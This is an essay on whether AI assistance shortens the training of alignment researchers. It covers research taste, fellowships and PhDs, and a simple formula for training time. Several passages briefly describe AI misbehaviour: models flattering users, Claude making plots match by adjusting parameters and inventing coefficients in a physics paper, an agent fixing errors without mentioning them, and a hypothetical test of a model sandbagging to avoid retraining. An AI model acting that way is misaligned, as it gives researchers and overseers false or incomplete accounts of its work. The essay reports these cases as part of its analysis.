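# Whether AI assistance shortens the training of alignment researchers

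## What an alignment researcher must learn and how long it takes

Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, and of finding out when they do not. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places this work on a spectrum from experiments on existing models to mathematical work on systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers at the experimental end test models for dangerous behaviour, study the computations inside them, or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model turns out to be untrustworthy. The field was tiny until recently, with around 300 people working in it in 2022 by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

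Newcomers usually need years before they can do alignment research on their own, and they now spend those years working with AI systems. A language model can act as an AI tutor, which explains, asks questions and comments while the learner does the work, or as a coding agent, which writes and runs the code for an experiment on a person's instructions. This help might shorten the training. It might also let newcomers produce papers without acquiring the judgment that senior researchers have, or change what a researcher needs to know. Nobody seems to have directly measured how long newcomers take to become independent, with or without AI. Most of the evidence therefore concerns related questions, such as how students learn with AI tutors, and only partly answers this one.

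### Independence and taste

Research independence is the ability to choose a worthwhile question, run the study and judge the result without close supervision. People in the field often use a related but more demanding term, "research lead". *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Adam Gleave, Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan, describes a research lead as someone who generates research ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to results. The essay, which mostly gives Gleave's own opinion, adds that a research lead has a distinctive agenda and can eventually supervise juniors. Research contributors carry out studies that someone else has chosen. They may be superb programmers, and they can have long and useful careers without ever picking a question.

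The two differ largely in research taste. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, defines it in *My research process* (2025) as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious right answer. His definition covers more than the ability to pick good problems.

Suppose a newcomer spends an afternoon training a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, and the probe seems to distinguish true statements from false ones. The newcomer must then decide whether it is detecting truth or only which sentences sound familiar, and whether a batch of examples that behaves oddly is the most interesting thing in the project or a formatting error. They must also judge whether one more experiment would settle the matter or just produce another ambiguous plot,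 and whether a probe for truth is worth another month. A researcher with taste gets these difficult decisions right more often than a beginner, though far from always.

Nanda breaks taste down further. Part of it is intuition that a result is exciting or that a line of work will lead nowhere. Part is explicit knowledge of how the models work and what researchers can and can't learn from each technique. A researcher also needs to know which problems in the field matter and what others have already tried, and needs enough conviction to keep going when experiments fail. Nanda finds that people generally acquire this conviction long before their intuitions justify it. A newcomer's confidence is therefore weak evidence of taste, and asking trainees whether they feel ready to work alone would be a poor way to measure independence.

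MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its summary of the interviews describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate, and the most elusive.

### Fast skills and slow skills

In September 2025 Nanda recommended a course of training to people entering mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It has three stages, and the early ones are short.

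Nanda says learning the basics should take at most one full-time working month, or about 200 hours. The newcomer writes a simple transformer (the network design behind current language models) from scratch, becomes fluent in linear algebra, and works through coding tutorials. The newcomer also learns a few core techniques well enough to program them, such as activation patching, in which the researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Reading papers comes second, and Nanda thinks academically minded people often make the mistake of spending months on it before writing any code.

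Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nobody expects the research questions to be good. Nanda tells people to borrow one, for instance by replicating a published result and extending it a little. Nanda also tells them to spend at least an hour afterwards working out what went well, what went badly and what they would do differently.

Newcomers then take on larger projects in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they drop the project unless it looks very promising, and the projects they keep become full-length research. They give serious attention to generating ideas and writing up results only at this stage, for which Nanda sets no length.

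The parts of the course with a stated length add up to about two months, after which a newcomer should start doing real research but is still far from doing it independently. Other branches of alignment may well take longer to learn, since Nanda regards mechanistic interpretability as unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. The course is also designed for learners who use AI, so the two months are not a baseline for training without it. Nanda wants learners to use a language model only as a tutor while they do exercises, without pasting in its code, and to rely on AI coding tools once they are doing projects.

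Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a person finds out whether they did well, and the order of the stages follows from this.

| Feedback comes within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing experiment code; running and debugging it; interpreting a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; recognising a bad idea without first spending a project on it |
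| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

The rows overlap somewhat. Nanda notes that some of the quick skills include slow ones, such as spotting a subtle bug or noticing that a result doesn't support the claim it seems to support. A researcher notices a crash immediately, but may not find out for weeks that a program that runs smoothly is measuring the wrong thing.

Training takes years mainly because slow feedback limits how many attempts a researcher gets. A person debugging code gets feedback many times a day, but Gleave reckons that testing one research idea empirically could easily take six months. A researcher who learned to choose problems only from finished projects would therefore get feedback about twice a year. Nanda advises beginners to put off the skills that are slow to learn and work around lacking them, chiefly by taking questions from papers or a mentor. This is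 sensible, but it means a newcomer can be productive for quite some time before practising the part of the job that takes longest to learn.

### The usual routes

A PhD is the longest of the common routes. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports that people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 7.0 years from the start of graduate school, which includes any earlier master's study. These figures are reliable, but they cover all 2,595 computing graduates, of whom presumably only a small fraction worked on alignment.

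Gleave thinks a PhD should be the default for anyone who wants to become a research lead, because students have to come up with their own ideas and get several years of funding to try two or more risky agendas. Gleave also credits the PhD with making it a habit to compare a method against a baseline, repeat a run with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, and says these are remarkably often missing from the work of people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. One reader of the essay objected that many programmes teach bad methods and reward writing that obscures. Gleave sympathised with much of this but replied that students can and should choose their advisors carefully. Gleave also concedes that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does very little to train them to judge whether the result would matter for safety.

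A MATS fellowship is much shorter. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the main programme is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, until 4 December, and the cohort that begins in January 2027 is scheduled to run for twelve. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of fellows who applied for the extension got it, and MATS says roughly 75% of all fellows continue. Most fellows therefore stay for about nine to fifteen months in total.

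Some people start in a junior post at a company that builds AI models. Anthropic runs a full-time, four-month fellowship and offered full-time jobs to over 40% of the fellows in earlier cohorts. Applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 need to program well in Python, but they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, according to *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice to students from USC Viterbi.

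Training in an ordinary junior job has no set length. Gleave expects a research engineer on a great team to learn execution skills faster than a PhD student would, but warns that managers in such teams often set the agenda, so juniors get little practice exploring their own ideas. Entering the field can also take a while. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but tells others to allow for possibly several years of building skills.

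### A first paper and independence

Trainees on any of the shorter routes can produce a first paper within months. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts of Anthropic's four-month programme produced papers. Nanda, who mentors at MATS, says that after a few months at MATS, people entirely new to interpretability often publish at a top conference.

How much a paper shows about a fellow's abilities depends on who made the decisions behind it. MATS describes how each of its mentors works, and the arrangements vary a lot. In the group that Anthropic researchers run, mentors pitch projects, and fellows state their preferences and can also pitch their own ideas. The primary mentor is then the main decision-maker at important milestones. Mentors in a group on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and leave tactical choices to the fellows. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows choose their own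 project, subject to agreement. In the more directed groups, a finished paper is good evidence that the fellow can run a study, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the question or judge the result, since someone senior did much of both.

According to MATS's interviews with people who hire from these programmes, three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who executes well under close supervision. This is a synthesis of impressions that no test supports, but the interviewees have good reason to want to tell the two apart.

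Gleave estimates that it typically takes around five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. The estimate is based on experience, and Gleave offers no data for it. It may also overstate the time to independence as defined here, because a research lead needs an agenda as well. The doctoral medians measure the time to a degree, but a student might be working independently in the third year or still not be at graduation. 80,000 Hours adds that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, which is equally consistent with long training being necessary and with universities admitting people who would have become research leads anyway.

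Gleave estimates that someone who starts a five-year training now would have about five years to work as a research lead if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrives in ten years, and none if it arrives within five. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes this year, but senior researchers who could mentor them are hard to find.

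### An illustration in arithmetic

A simple illustrative calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree about AI and research training. The numbers are invented, except for the six-month project length, which comes from Gleave.

A project cycle is one pass from a question, through experiments, to a result whose value someone can judge. Training time is the number of cycles a person needs multiplied by the length of each cycle. If a person needs eight six-month cycles to become independent, training takes four years.

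AI assistance can change how long training takes in three ways. It can make each cycle faster by a factor of s, the speed factor. It can also change how much a person learns from each cycle. The learning factor, λ, is the amount learned from an AI-assisted cycle as a fraction of the amount learned from an unassisted one. If λ is 0.5, the learner needs twice as many cycles to learn the same amount. Finally, the spread of AI can change how much a person must learn to count as independent. The requirement factor, r, is that amount relative to what it was before AI assistance.

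Each cycle now takes 1/s of its old length, and the learner needs r/λ times as many of them. Multiplying the two gives

new training time = old training time × r / (s × λ)

Here is how the four years come out under different assumptions:

| s | λ | r | Length of a cycle | Cycles needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 8 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 months | 10.7 | 2.7 years |
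| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 months | 20 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 months | 16 | 4 years |

If projects go twice as fast and each one teaches three quarters of what it used to, training shrinks by a third. If λ falls to 0.4 at the same speed, training takes a year longer than it did without AI, even though the newcomer finishes a project every three months and probably looks very productive. In the last row, AI speeds up the work and the learner still absorbs most of it, but becoming independent requires 50% more learning, so training takes as long as it did without AI. In general, training gets shorter only if s × λ is greater than r. When projects go twice as fast and the requirements don't change, the break-even value of λ is 0.5.

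People who expect AI to shorten the training mostly rely on s. They think projects will go so much faster that some loss of learning per project won't matter. Those who think AI weakens the training can accept that projects will go faster, but they think λ may be low because a newcomer who watches an AI do the work may learn little from it. A good AI tutor might instead push λ above 1, so that a newcomer learns more from an assisted project than from an unassisted one. Others think r has changed. It could have risen if a researcher must now be able to check large amounts of work done by machines, or fallen if independence no longer requires much coding skill.

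The formula is crude in some ways that matter. It treats cycles as interchangeable, but a first project mostly teaches debugging and how to read a result, while an eighth may teach when to abandon a direction. It also leaves out what a researcher learns without running a cycle, such as from a mentor's verdict on an idea, which can come within a week.

The speed factor s has to cover the entire cycle, including the parts that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a coding agent makes half of a six-month project four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project now takes 3.75 months, so s is only 1.6.

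The values of s and λ are also unlikely to be independent. Delegation, where the newcomer has the AI do a task and accepts the result with little examination, would tend to both raise s and lower λ. Using the same model as a tutor might lower s and raise λ.

The biggest simplification is probably using a single λ for every skill, since a person may keep learning one skill at nearly the old rate while hardly learning another. Suppose debugging takes three unassisted cycles to learn and choosing problems takes eight, both are learned during the same projects, and AI halves the length of a cycle to three months. A newcomer who lets the AI do most of the debugging might have a λ of 0.4 for debugging and 0.9 for choosing problems. Debugging then takes 7.5 cycles to learn, or about 22 months, and choosing problems takes 8.9 cycles, or about 27 months. The slower skill sets the total, so learning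 debugging inefficiently hardly matters. If λ were 0.4 for choosing problems instead, the training would take 20 cycles, or five years, however quickly the newcomer learned debugging.

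## The view that AI assistance shortens the training

The case for shorter training is that AI can give newcomers more time to practise research judgment. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in a July 2025 interview that most of a researcher's time goes on writing code. That leaves much less for the decisions that take years to learn, such as which project to take up or when to drop one. If AI does much of the coding and answers questions that would otherwise wait for a colleague, a newcomer can get through more projects in a year and practise those decisions more often, even if AI doesn't teach judgment itself.

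### Using models to enter the field

Interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Nanda whether junior people can now reach the frontier of a field faster than four years earlier. Nanda replied "Oh, so much" and said that anyone entering a field without using language models is making a mistake. Wiblin called the models a superpower that earlier generations of junior researchers lacked.

In mid-2025, Nanda thought models were quite bad at matching experts but pretty good at performing at a junior's level, which makes them most useful to people below that level. Someone two weeks into the field will often get a better answer from a model than they could have given themselves, while an expert asking about their own specialty may get a worse one. Nanda accepts that the answers are sometimes wrong, but points out that junior colleagues are unreliable too.

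The comparison with junior researchers now seems to understate what AI systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

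Nanda thinks many learners use models too passively. They paste in a paper and read the summary, but can't tell whether they understood it. Nanda suggests asking the model for exercises and questions, answering them, and then asking what the answers missed. Learners can also explain the whole paper to the model in their own words and have it correct the explanation. Nanda recommends giving the model key papers and literature reviews to work from, and asking it "What am I missing?" about a rough plan for getting into the field.

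Models tend to flatter the person asking, which is a serious problem for a learner who wants corrections. Nanda suggests attributing the work to someone else, so that criticism becomes the pleasing response. The learner might say that a friend wrote the explanation and will be upset by anything less than brutal honesty. Nanda tried this on a blog post and got feedback with sections headed "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". For factual claims, Nanda suggests asking a model from another company to find the flaws in the first model's answer. The second model may find flaws that aren't there, but Nanda prefers that problem to flattery.

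Nanda had mentored about 50 people before giving this advice, and has also seen fellows at MATS improve as the tools did. This testimony is informed, but Nanda did not compare learners who followed the advice with learners who didn't.

### Letting AI write the project code

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, takes a stronger line on code. In March 2026 it published advice for people on its project sprint, in which newcomers spend about 30 hours on a small piece of research. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells them to have AI write all of it. ("Vibe-coding" means describing what a program should do and letting a model write it.)

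BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should pick one. It picks research taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments, form hypotheses worth testing and revise one's intuitions after a surprise. Taste develops only through many iterations, and participants get through fewer of them if they spend hours coding an experiment that AI could code in minutes. They can use the saved time to run another experiment or write up the project, which BlueDot thinks brings useful feedback and the next opportunity. BlueDot also says nobody will be impressed by how much of the code a human wrote.

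Newcomers can finish a project in a short sprint. BlueDot Impact (2026) published several from its January round, which ran for five weeks. In one, Ivan Wiryadi tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect high-stakes conversations and found that they worked almost as well on Indonesian text as on the original benchmarks. He concluded that the larger drop in performance from artificial training examples to realistic ones was the more pressing concern, which is the kind of judgment BlueDot wants people to practise. Another participant, Mutalib Begmuratov, planned to replicate a study of attacks written as poetry, found that the paper gave too little detail, and switched to a different replication after talking to a mentor. These projects show what people can do in five weeks with a mentor, but they don't show how much AI helped, because there was no comparison group who coded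 by hand.

Nanda would have beginners leave research taste until later, while BlueDot wants them to practise it in their first 30 hours. They probably disagree partly because of scale, since a participant can learn within a sprint whether an experiment was informative, but can hardly learn whether the whole direction was worth a year. But if taste comes partly from writing and debugging experiments, BlueDot's participants are skipping some of the preparation for it.

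BlueDot Impact also thinks it can shorten training by other means. In *Programs*, it advertises a full-time, in-person fellowship for early 2027 that offers "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks", and it doesn't credit AI tools for the speed. If newcomers start progressing faster, better courses may be part of the reason.

### How the time savings would arise

AI assistance saves time most simply by answering background questions. A newcomer reading a paper may need to know what a term means, why the researchers chose a particular baseline, or which library function loads the model. Each answer used to take a search or a message to someone busy. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and found that they now took questions to its model Claude first that they used to ask colleagues. At OpenAI, posts to one of the main technical help channels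 have fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. However, most of these people already knew their field, and OpenAI's figures concern technical support, so these findings provide little evidence about how well a model explains a difficult concept to a beginner.

Bugs take up more time, and a beginner can lose days to one. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude in the Anthropic survey, reported by 55% of respondents. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the programmer Kent Beck writes that AI collapses the search space for junior developers, so someone who would have spent three hours working out which interface to use spends twenty minutes weighing the options an AI found. But some Anthropic staff spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or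 work out what it did.

Faster coding also allows more experiments per month, which matters most for the claim about judgment. Nanda suggests that researchers think of themselves as neural networks in training, whose intuitions improve with plenty of good data, and says that people who iterate fast produce strikingly more than others. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Use of coding agents rose over the same period, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew a lot, so AI assistance can't explain the whole increase. More experiments also give better data only if the researcher thinks about each result, and a researcher may learn no more from ten variations of a badly designed test than from one.

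Finally, a model is available when no mentor is. Nanda puts MATS fellows in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, often without reading their code. Nanda considers this enough because an experienced researcher can judge priorities quickly, whereas writing the code for them would take far too long. For the rest of the week, the pair can ask a model about problems such as a strange plot, even late at night. But the help they get depends on what they ask. Beck calls AI an endlessly patient tutor that is unlikely to volunteer learning opportunities, while a good mentor will often raise a problem the fellow hadn't noticed.

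### A 26-week project

To see how much these savings could add up to, suppose a newcomer's project takes 26 weeks without AI, and that AI greatly shortens the coding, halves the time spent reading and writing, and doesn't change the time everything else takes.

| Part of the project | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 10 | 3 |
| Reading | 4 | 2 |
| Waiting for runs | 4 | 4 |
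| Thinking and mentor meetings | 4 | 4 |
| Writing up | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 15 |

The speed factor s is 26/15, or about 1.7. If each project teaches as much as before, someone who needs eight such projects to become independent would finish in 120 weeks, or 2.3 years, instead of four years. By the formula for training time, the training still gets shorter as long as an assisted project teaches more than about 58% of what an unassisted one does.

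The example also shows why some people find the case attractive even though AI doesn't speed up the thinking. If each project takes 26 weeks, a newcomer spends about 8 weeks a year thinking and meeting a mentor. If each takes 15 weeks, that rises to almost 14 weeks a year, so the newcomer gets much more practice at the slow skills.

Even if AI cut the time spent coding, reading and writing to zero, the 8 weeks of waiting and thinking would remain, so s could not exceed 26/8, or 3.25. Well before s reached that limit, the newcomer would gain more from faster computers than from a better coding agent. Halving the coding time again, from 3 weeks to 1.5, would raise s to 1.9, while halving the waiting would raise it to 2. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power to become the bottlenecks in its own work.

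The limit isn't quite fixed, because a newcomer can read or write during a long run, and an AI that helped with the thinking would lower the 8 weeks. But the limit can also get tighter, as one experienced researcher found. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a team developing a method for breaking a network's parameters into understandable parts. The team tried many variants on toy models, checking the metrics and adjusting the training process each time. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, could make this work three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier. Two months later the team had moved to real models. Runs that had taken under an hour now took more than three, and the results were less clear. The researcher cut the estimated speedup for the current work to between 1.5 and 2 times.

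A similar change in the 26-week example might double the waiting to 8 weeks. The project would then take 30 weeks without AI and 19 with it, so s would fall to 1.6 and could never exceed 2.5. A newcomer whose first projects use small models may therefore get a larger speed-up than they will later.

Mentor time is another constraint. At an hour and a half a week, a pair of fellows gets 39 hours with Nanda over 26 weeks but only 22.5 over 15. Keeping the total the same would take 2.6 hours a week, and mentors are already scarce.

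Newcomers may also prefer not to finish early. BlueDot wants participants to spend the saved time on further questions and experiments, and Anthropic's staff seem to have done something similar. They reported being 50% more productive on average, mainly because they produced more; the time they spent on each kind of task fell only slightly. A newcomer who puts all 11 saved weeks back into the project still takes 26 weeks, so s stays at 1. Any gain must then come from learning more per project, which would put the learning factor, λ, above 1. That may well be the better use of the time, but the same 11 weeks can't also be counted as shortening the project.

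### Faster output and faster learning

The main objection is that a newcomer who produces results faster hasn't necessarily learned faster. Someone could finish three projects a year and remain a poor judge of which projects to do. Some of Anthropic's staff have felt this problem themselves, and one said that when output comes so easily, it gets harder to take the time to learn anything. Newcomers also lack the skills that those staff could already rely on.

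Beck replies that this depends on how people spend the time they save. Beck tells companies to manage junior developers "for learning, not production". After finishing a task, a junior should ask how else they could have done it, whether they can now simplify the code, and which tests are missing, before starting another feature. Beck thinks juniors who work this way get up to speed dramatically faster, and gives an example in which training falls from 24 months to 9. If 20% of juniors leave each year, about 36% quit before the company recovers its investment when training takes 24 months, compared with 15% when it takes 9. Alignment programmes that lose people to better-paid work could also benefit from shorter training.

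The nine-month figure is Beck's illustration, not a measurement. It also covers only the time until a developer is worth more than they cost, which is a much lower bar than research independence. Beck acknowledges that the faster training won't happen by itself. This weakens the argument when it is applied to alignment trainees, who often need a paper for their next application and so have a strong reason to put output ahead of learning.

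BlueDot replies that the sprint was never meant to teach coding. It agrees that participants must be sure their code runs the experiment they intended, and tells them to ask the model for a summary and keep questioning it until they are confident. This seems too optimistic for beginners. If some of the sentences used to test a truth probe were also in its training data, the probe would get a high score, and the model that made the mistake might well describe the two sets as separate. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a clever but dangerous fix, as a talented beginner might. Spotting the danger took experience. Asking a model from another company, as Nanda does, would catch some of these errors, but the newcomer would still have to decide which model is right.

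Nanda's rule of using AI only as a tutor for coding exercises is an exception to the advice to use AI for code. It applies whenever the main benefit of a task is the experience, because people who don't write the code themselves won't understand it. It doesn't apply to throwaway scripts. BlueDot likewise says there is "a time and a place" for writing everything by hand.

The exception needn't add much time. Suppose a newcomer hand-codes the first two of eight projects, using AI only for the reading and writing in those two. They take 22 weeks each and the other six take 15 each, for a total of 134 weeks. This is 14 weeks longer than using AI for all the coding, but still well short of the original 208.

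## The view that AI assistance weakens the training

Hand-coding two of eight projects is an easy precaution, but people who think AI assistance weakens the training doubt that two are enough. They think research judgment develops through years of work that looks like drudgery, so a newcomer who hands most of that work to an AI may finish every project on time without acquiring that judgment.

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the astrophysicist Karamanis (2026) imagines two PhD students, Alice and Bob. Their supervisor gives each a project that would take an expert a month or two and should take a beginner about a year. Alice works through the papers herself, gets confused and writes her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the article. Both publish a solid paper, and their supervisor can't tell them apart despite meeting them every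 week. But Alice can now tell from a plot that the normalisation is wrong, while Bob, without the agent, is no more capable than a first-year student.

Bob's learning factor, λ, is close to zero. If it were 0.1, projects would have to go ten times faster to keep training the same length. That is about three times the largest speedup AI could achieve in the 26-week example. Alice and Bob are invented, so their story illustrates the worry without showing that it is justified.

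### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The worry rests on an older idea about skill, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) expressed in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until they had applied it with patients. Teaching helps, but students always have to work out something that the teacher couldn't put into words.

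In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff, and even they often failed after the first visit.

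Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group got theirs to work with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

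Some of the physicists also withheld information on purpose, so the lasers aren't a pure case of knowledge that nobody could express. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge, including tricks that experts conceal, things they have to demonstrate, and habits that matter without their realising it. Collins expects many of these habits to become explicit as a field matures. Only abilities like speaking one's native language grammatically may resist explanation permanently.

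Tutorials can teach much of what an alignment newcomer learns, including linear algebra and activation patching. The skills more likely to be tacit are sensing when a result looks too clean, judging which anomalies deserve a day's work, and knowing when to give up. Mathematicians have a similar feel for proofs, and the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes PhD students gaining it by working through technical details for years.

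Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a model hides its abilities when warned that a high score will lead its developers to retrain it. The model scores 74% on a maths test without the warning and 51% with it. The score drops because the warning makes the model reason at greater length, so many answers hit the length limit before reaching a final number, and the scoring script marks them wrong. The drop could be mistaken for deliberate underperformance, which would be an important finding.

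A researcher who has lost two days to cut-off answers before will probably read twenty transcripts before believing the 51%, and might explain only that the drop looked too big. It is easy to write down that one should count the blank answers, but hard to write down which of a hundred possible checks a particular result calls for. People plausibly learn to choose the right check by debugging many false results of their own.

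### Fewer errors met and solved

Karamanis writes that "the failures are the curriculum". For example, if a length limit is cutting off a model's answers and a coding agent raises it before the newcomer sees any results, the experiment is correct but the newcomer learns nothing about cut-off answers.

Some students describe this happening to them. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 for about 50 minutes each. Eight were "juniors", students or recent graduates who were heading for a software job but didn't yet have one. The other six were engineers with at least six years of experience. Yu and Moon coded passages of the transcripts, grouped them into themes and looked for cases that didn't fit.

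All eight juniors said they could now get good results without the struggle that coursework used to involve. One had seen only good examples and so didn't know what bad ones looked like. Another had taken a machine learning course and a deep learning course and got the same grade in both, but felt that the second had mostly taught him to use GPT. Yu and Moon describe this as nearly a controlled comparison, which overstates the evidence, since it is one person's memory of two different courses. The same student had tried to do assignments without AI, but gave up when everyone else was getting almost perfect scores with it.

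Yu and Moon connect these accounts with two ideas from the psychology of learning. Work on "productive failure" finds that people understand a solution better if they first struggle with the problem and fail than if they get the explanation first. "Desirable difficulties" are conditions that slow learners down at first but help them remember and apply the material later. If both ideas hold for research, smooth progress on a first project is weak evidence that the newcomer is learning.

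The loss could be large. Suppose a project contains 20 errors that would distort its results, and a newcomer without AI finds and fixes all of them. If an agent fixes 16 without mentioning them, the newcomer deals with only four, so λ for recognising such errors is 0.2. Even if projects go twice as fast, the newcomer deals with only eight errors in the time it used to take to deal with 20.

The earlier arithmetic treated debugging and choosing problems as separate skills, so a low λ for debugging did little harm. Karamanis thinks the boring and important parts of research can't be separated, and that a researcher may not discover for three years which afternoon of debugging taught them something fundamental. If spotting false results is part of judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, researchers who get less practice at spotting them will also be slower to learn that judgment. BlueDot's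 advice on code assumes that the skills can be separated. Both positions rest on experience, and trials of people learning to code with AI test only debugging, not the choice of problems.

Karamanis probably overstates the value of grunt work. An afternoon spent on incompatible software versions teaches very little about language models, so newcomers lose little by skipping it. Agents are also best at handling obvious errors, such as crashes. The silent errors they leave behind may be more instructive, if the newcomer notices them.

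### Checking work one could not have done

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude through a theoretical physics paper in two weeks. *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that the project would otherwise have taken Schwartz about four months, and a graduate student up to two years.

By Karamanis's account, Claude had a complete, professional-looking draft after three days, but it was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match and invented coefficients. Schwartz grew suspicious of one logarithmic term because he had calculated similar terms by hand many times. Karamanis concludes that a student in Schwartz's position would have ended up with a wrong paper without knowing it.

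That is probably true of a beginner working alone with the models of early 2026. Karamanis also argues that better models will only make the problem harder to see. This is less convincing. The remaining errors may well be subtler, but there should also be fewer of them, and the essay doesn't show that the added subtlety would outweigh the drop in number.

One engineer told Yu and Moon that AI has made code very easy to generate but that verifying it still takes a lot of work. A student recalled presenting AI-generated material at an internship that they had neither understood nor had time to check, and some hiring managers complain about juniors who accept AI code uncritically. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* that automated research can look polished while relying on an invalid evaluation, for instance because test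 questions leaked into the training data or someone chose the benchmark after seeing the results. They call their list of risks intentionally exaggerated, so it is best read as an upper bound.

Missed errors also spoil the feedback that taste depends on. A newcomer who never discovers the cut-off answers will believe that models hide their abilities when threatened with retraining, and may build the next project on that belief. λ could even be negative for that cycle, because the newcomer's intuitions have become worse.

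Checking a result often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who couldn't write the code for a probe can still train it on randomly shuffled labels and check whether its accuracy on fresh examples falls to chance. They can also plant a known effect in the data and check whether the analysis finds it. A mentor can teach these controls in an afternoon, and they catch some errors whose cause the newcomer would never have guessed. But a probe meant to detect true sentences that instead detects familiar ones would pass the shuffled-label test, and the newcomer would need to suspect familiarity to design a test for it.

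### Fewer junior tasks for a mentor to see

Newcomers also learn by doing small jobs for someone senior, who sees how they work and corrects them. AI can remove those jobs. The best-studied parallel is surgery, where robots let senior surgeons operate with much less help.

Beane (2018), in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, describes two years of research on how surgical residents learned to use a four-armed robot. He compared robotic with traditional open surgery at five hospitals. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that this covered 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total, though Beane's 2018 article puts the number of operations in the hundreds. Beane then interviewed people at 13 more teaching hospitals, including senior surgeons and trainees those surgeons considered high-performing or average.

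In open surgery, the senior surgeon can't do most of the work without a resident's hands in the patient. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet away and controls all the instruments alone. Residents held a suction tool at the bedside or watched from a second console. Beane estimated in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". When they did operate, the surgeon corrected them constantly and in public, and could take the controls away completely. One resident compared this to sitting in the corner with a dunce cap. Residents still finished training with full legal authority to perform robotic surgery, although Beane thought at most one in five at top institutions were learning it successfully, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*.

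The few who succeeded used methods that, according to Beane's journal paper, *Shadow Learning* (2018), went against professional norms and sometimes hospital policy. Some specialised in robotics very early, and so got less of the general training they would need if a robotic operation went wrong and they had to open the patient. Others practised on simulators and studied videos; one watched an hour-long recording perhaps 200 times. But many public recordings showed operations in which nothing went wrong, and senior surgeons complained that the simulators didn't include enough mistakes to recover from. A third group found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Residents who became skilled this way then got more time at the console, which left less for everyone else.

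The senior engineers in Yu and Moon's study describe something similar in software. Most said they now use AI for routine tasks they would once have given to a junior. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won. Yet he credited his own skill to years of the same menial work, and said nobody has worked out who will become the next senior engineers.

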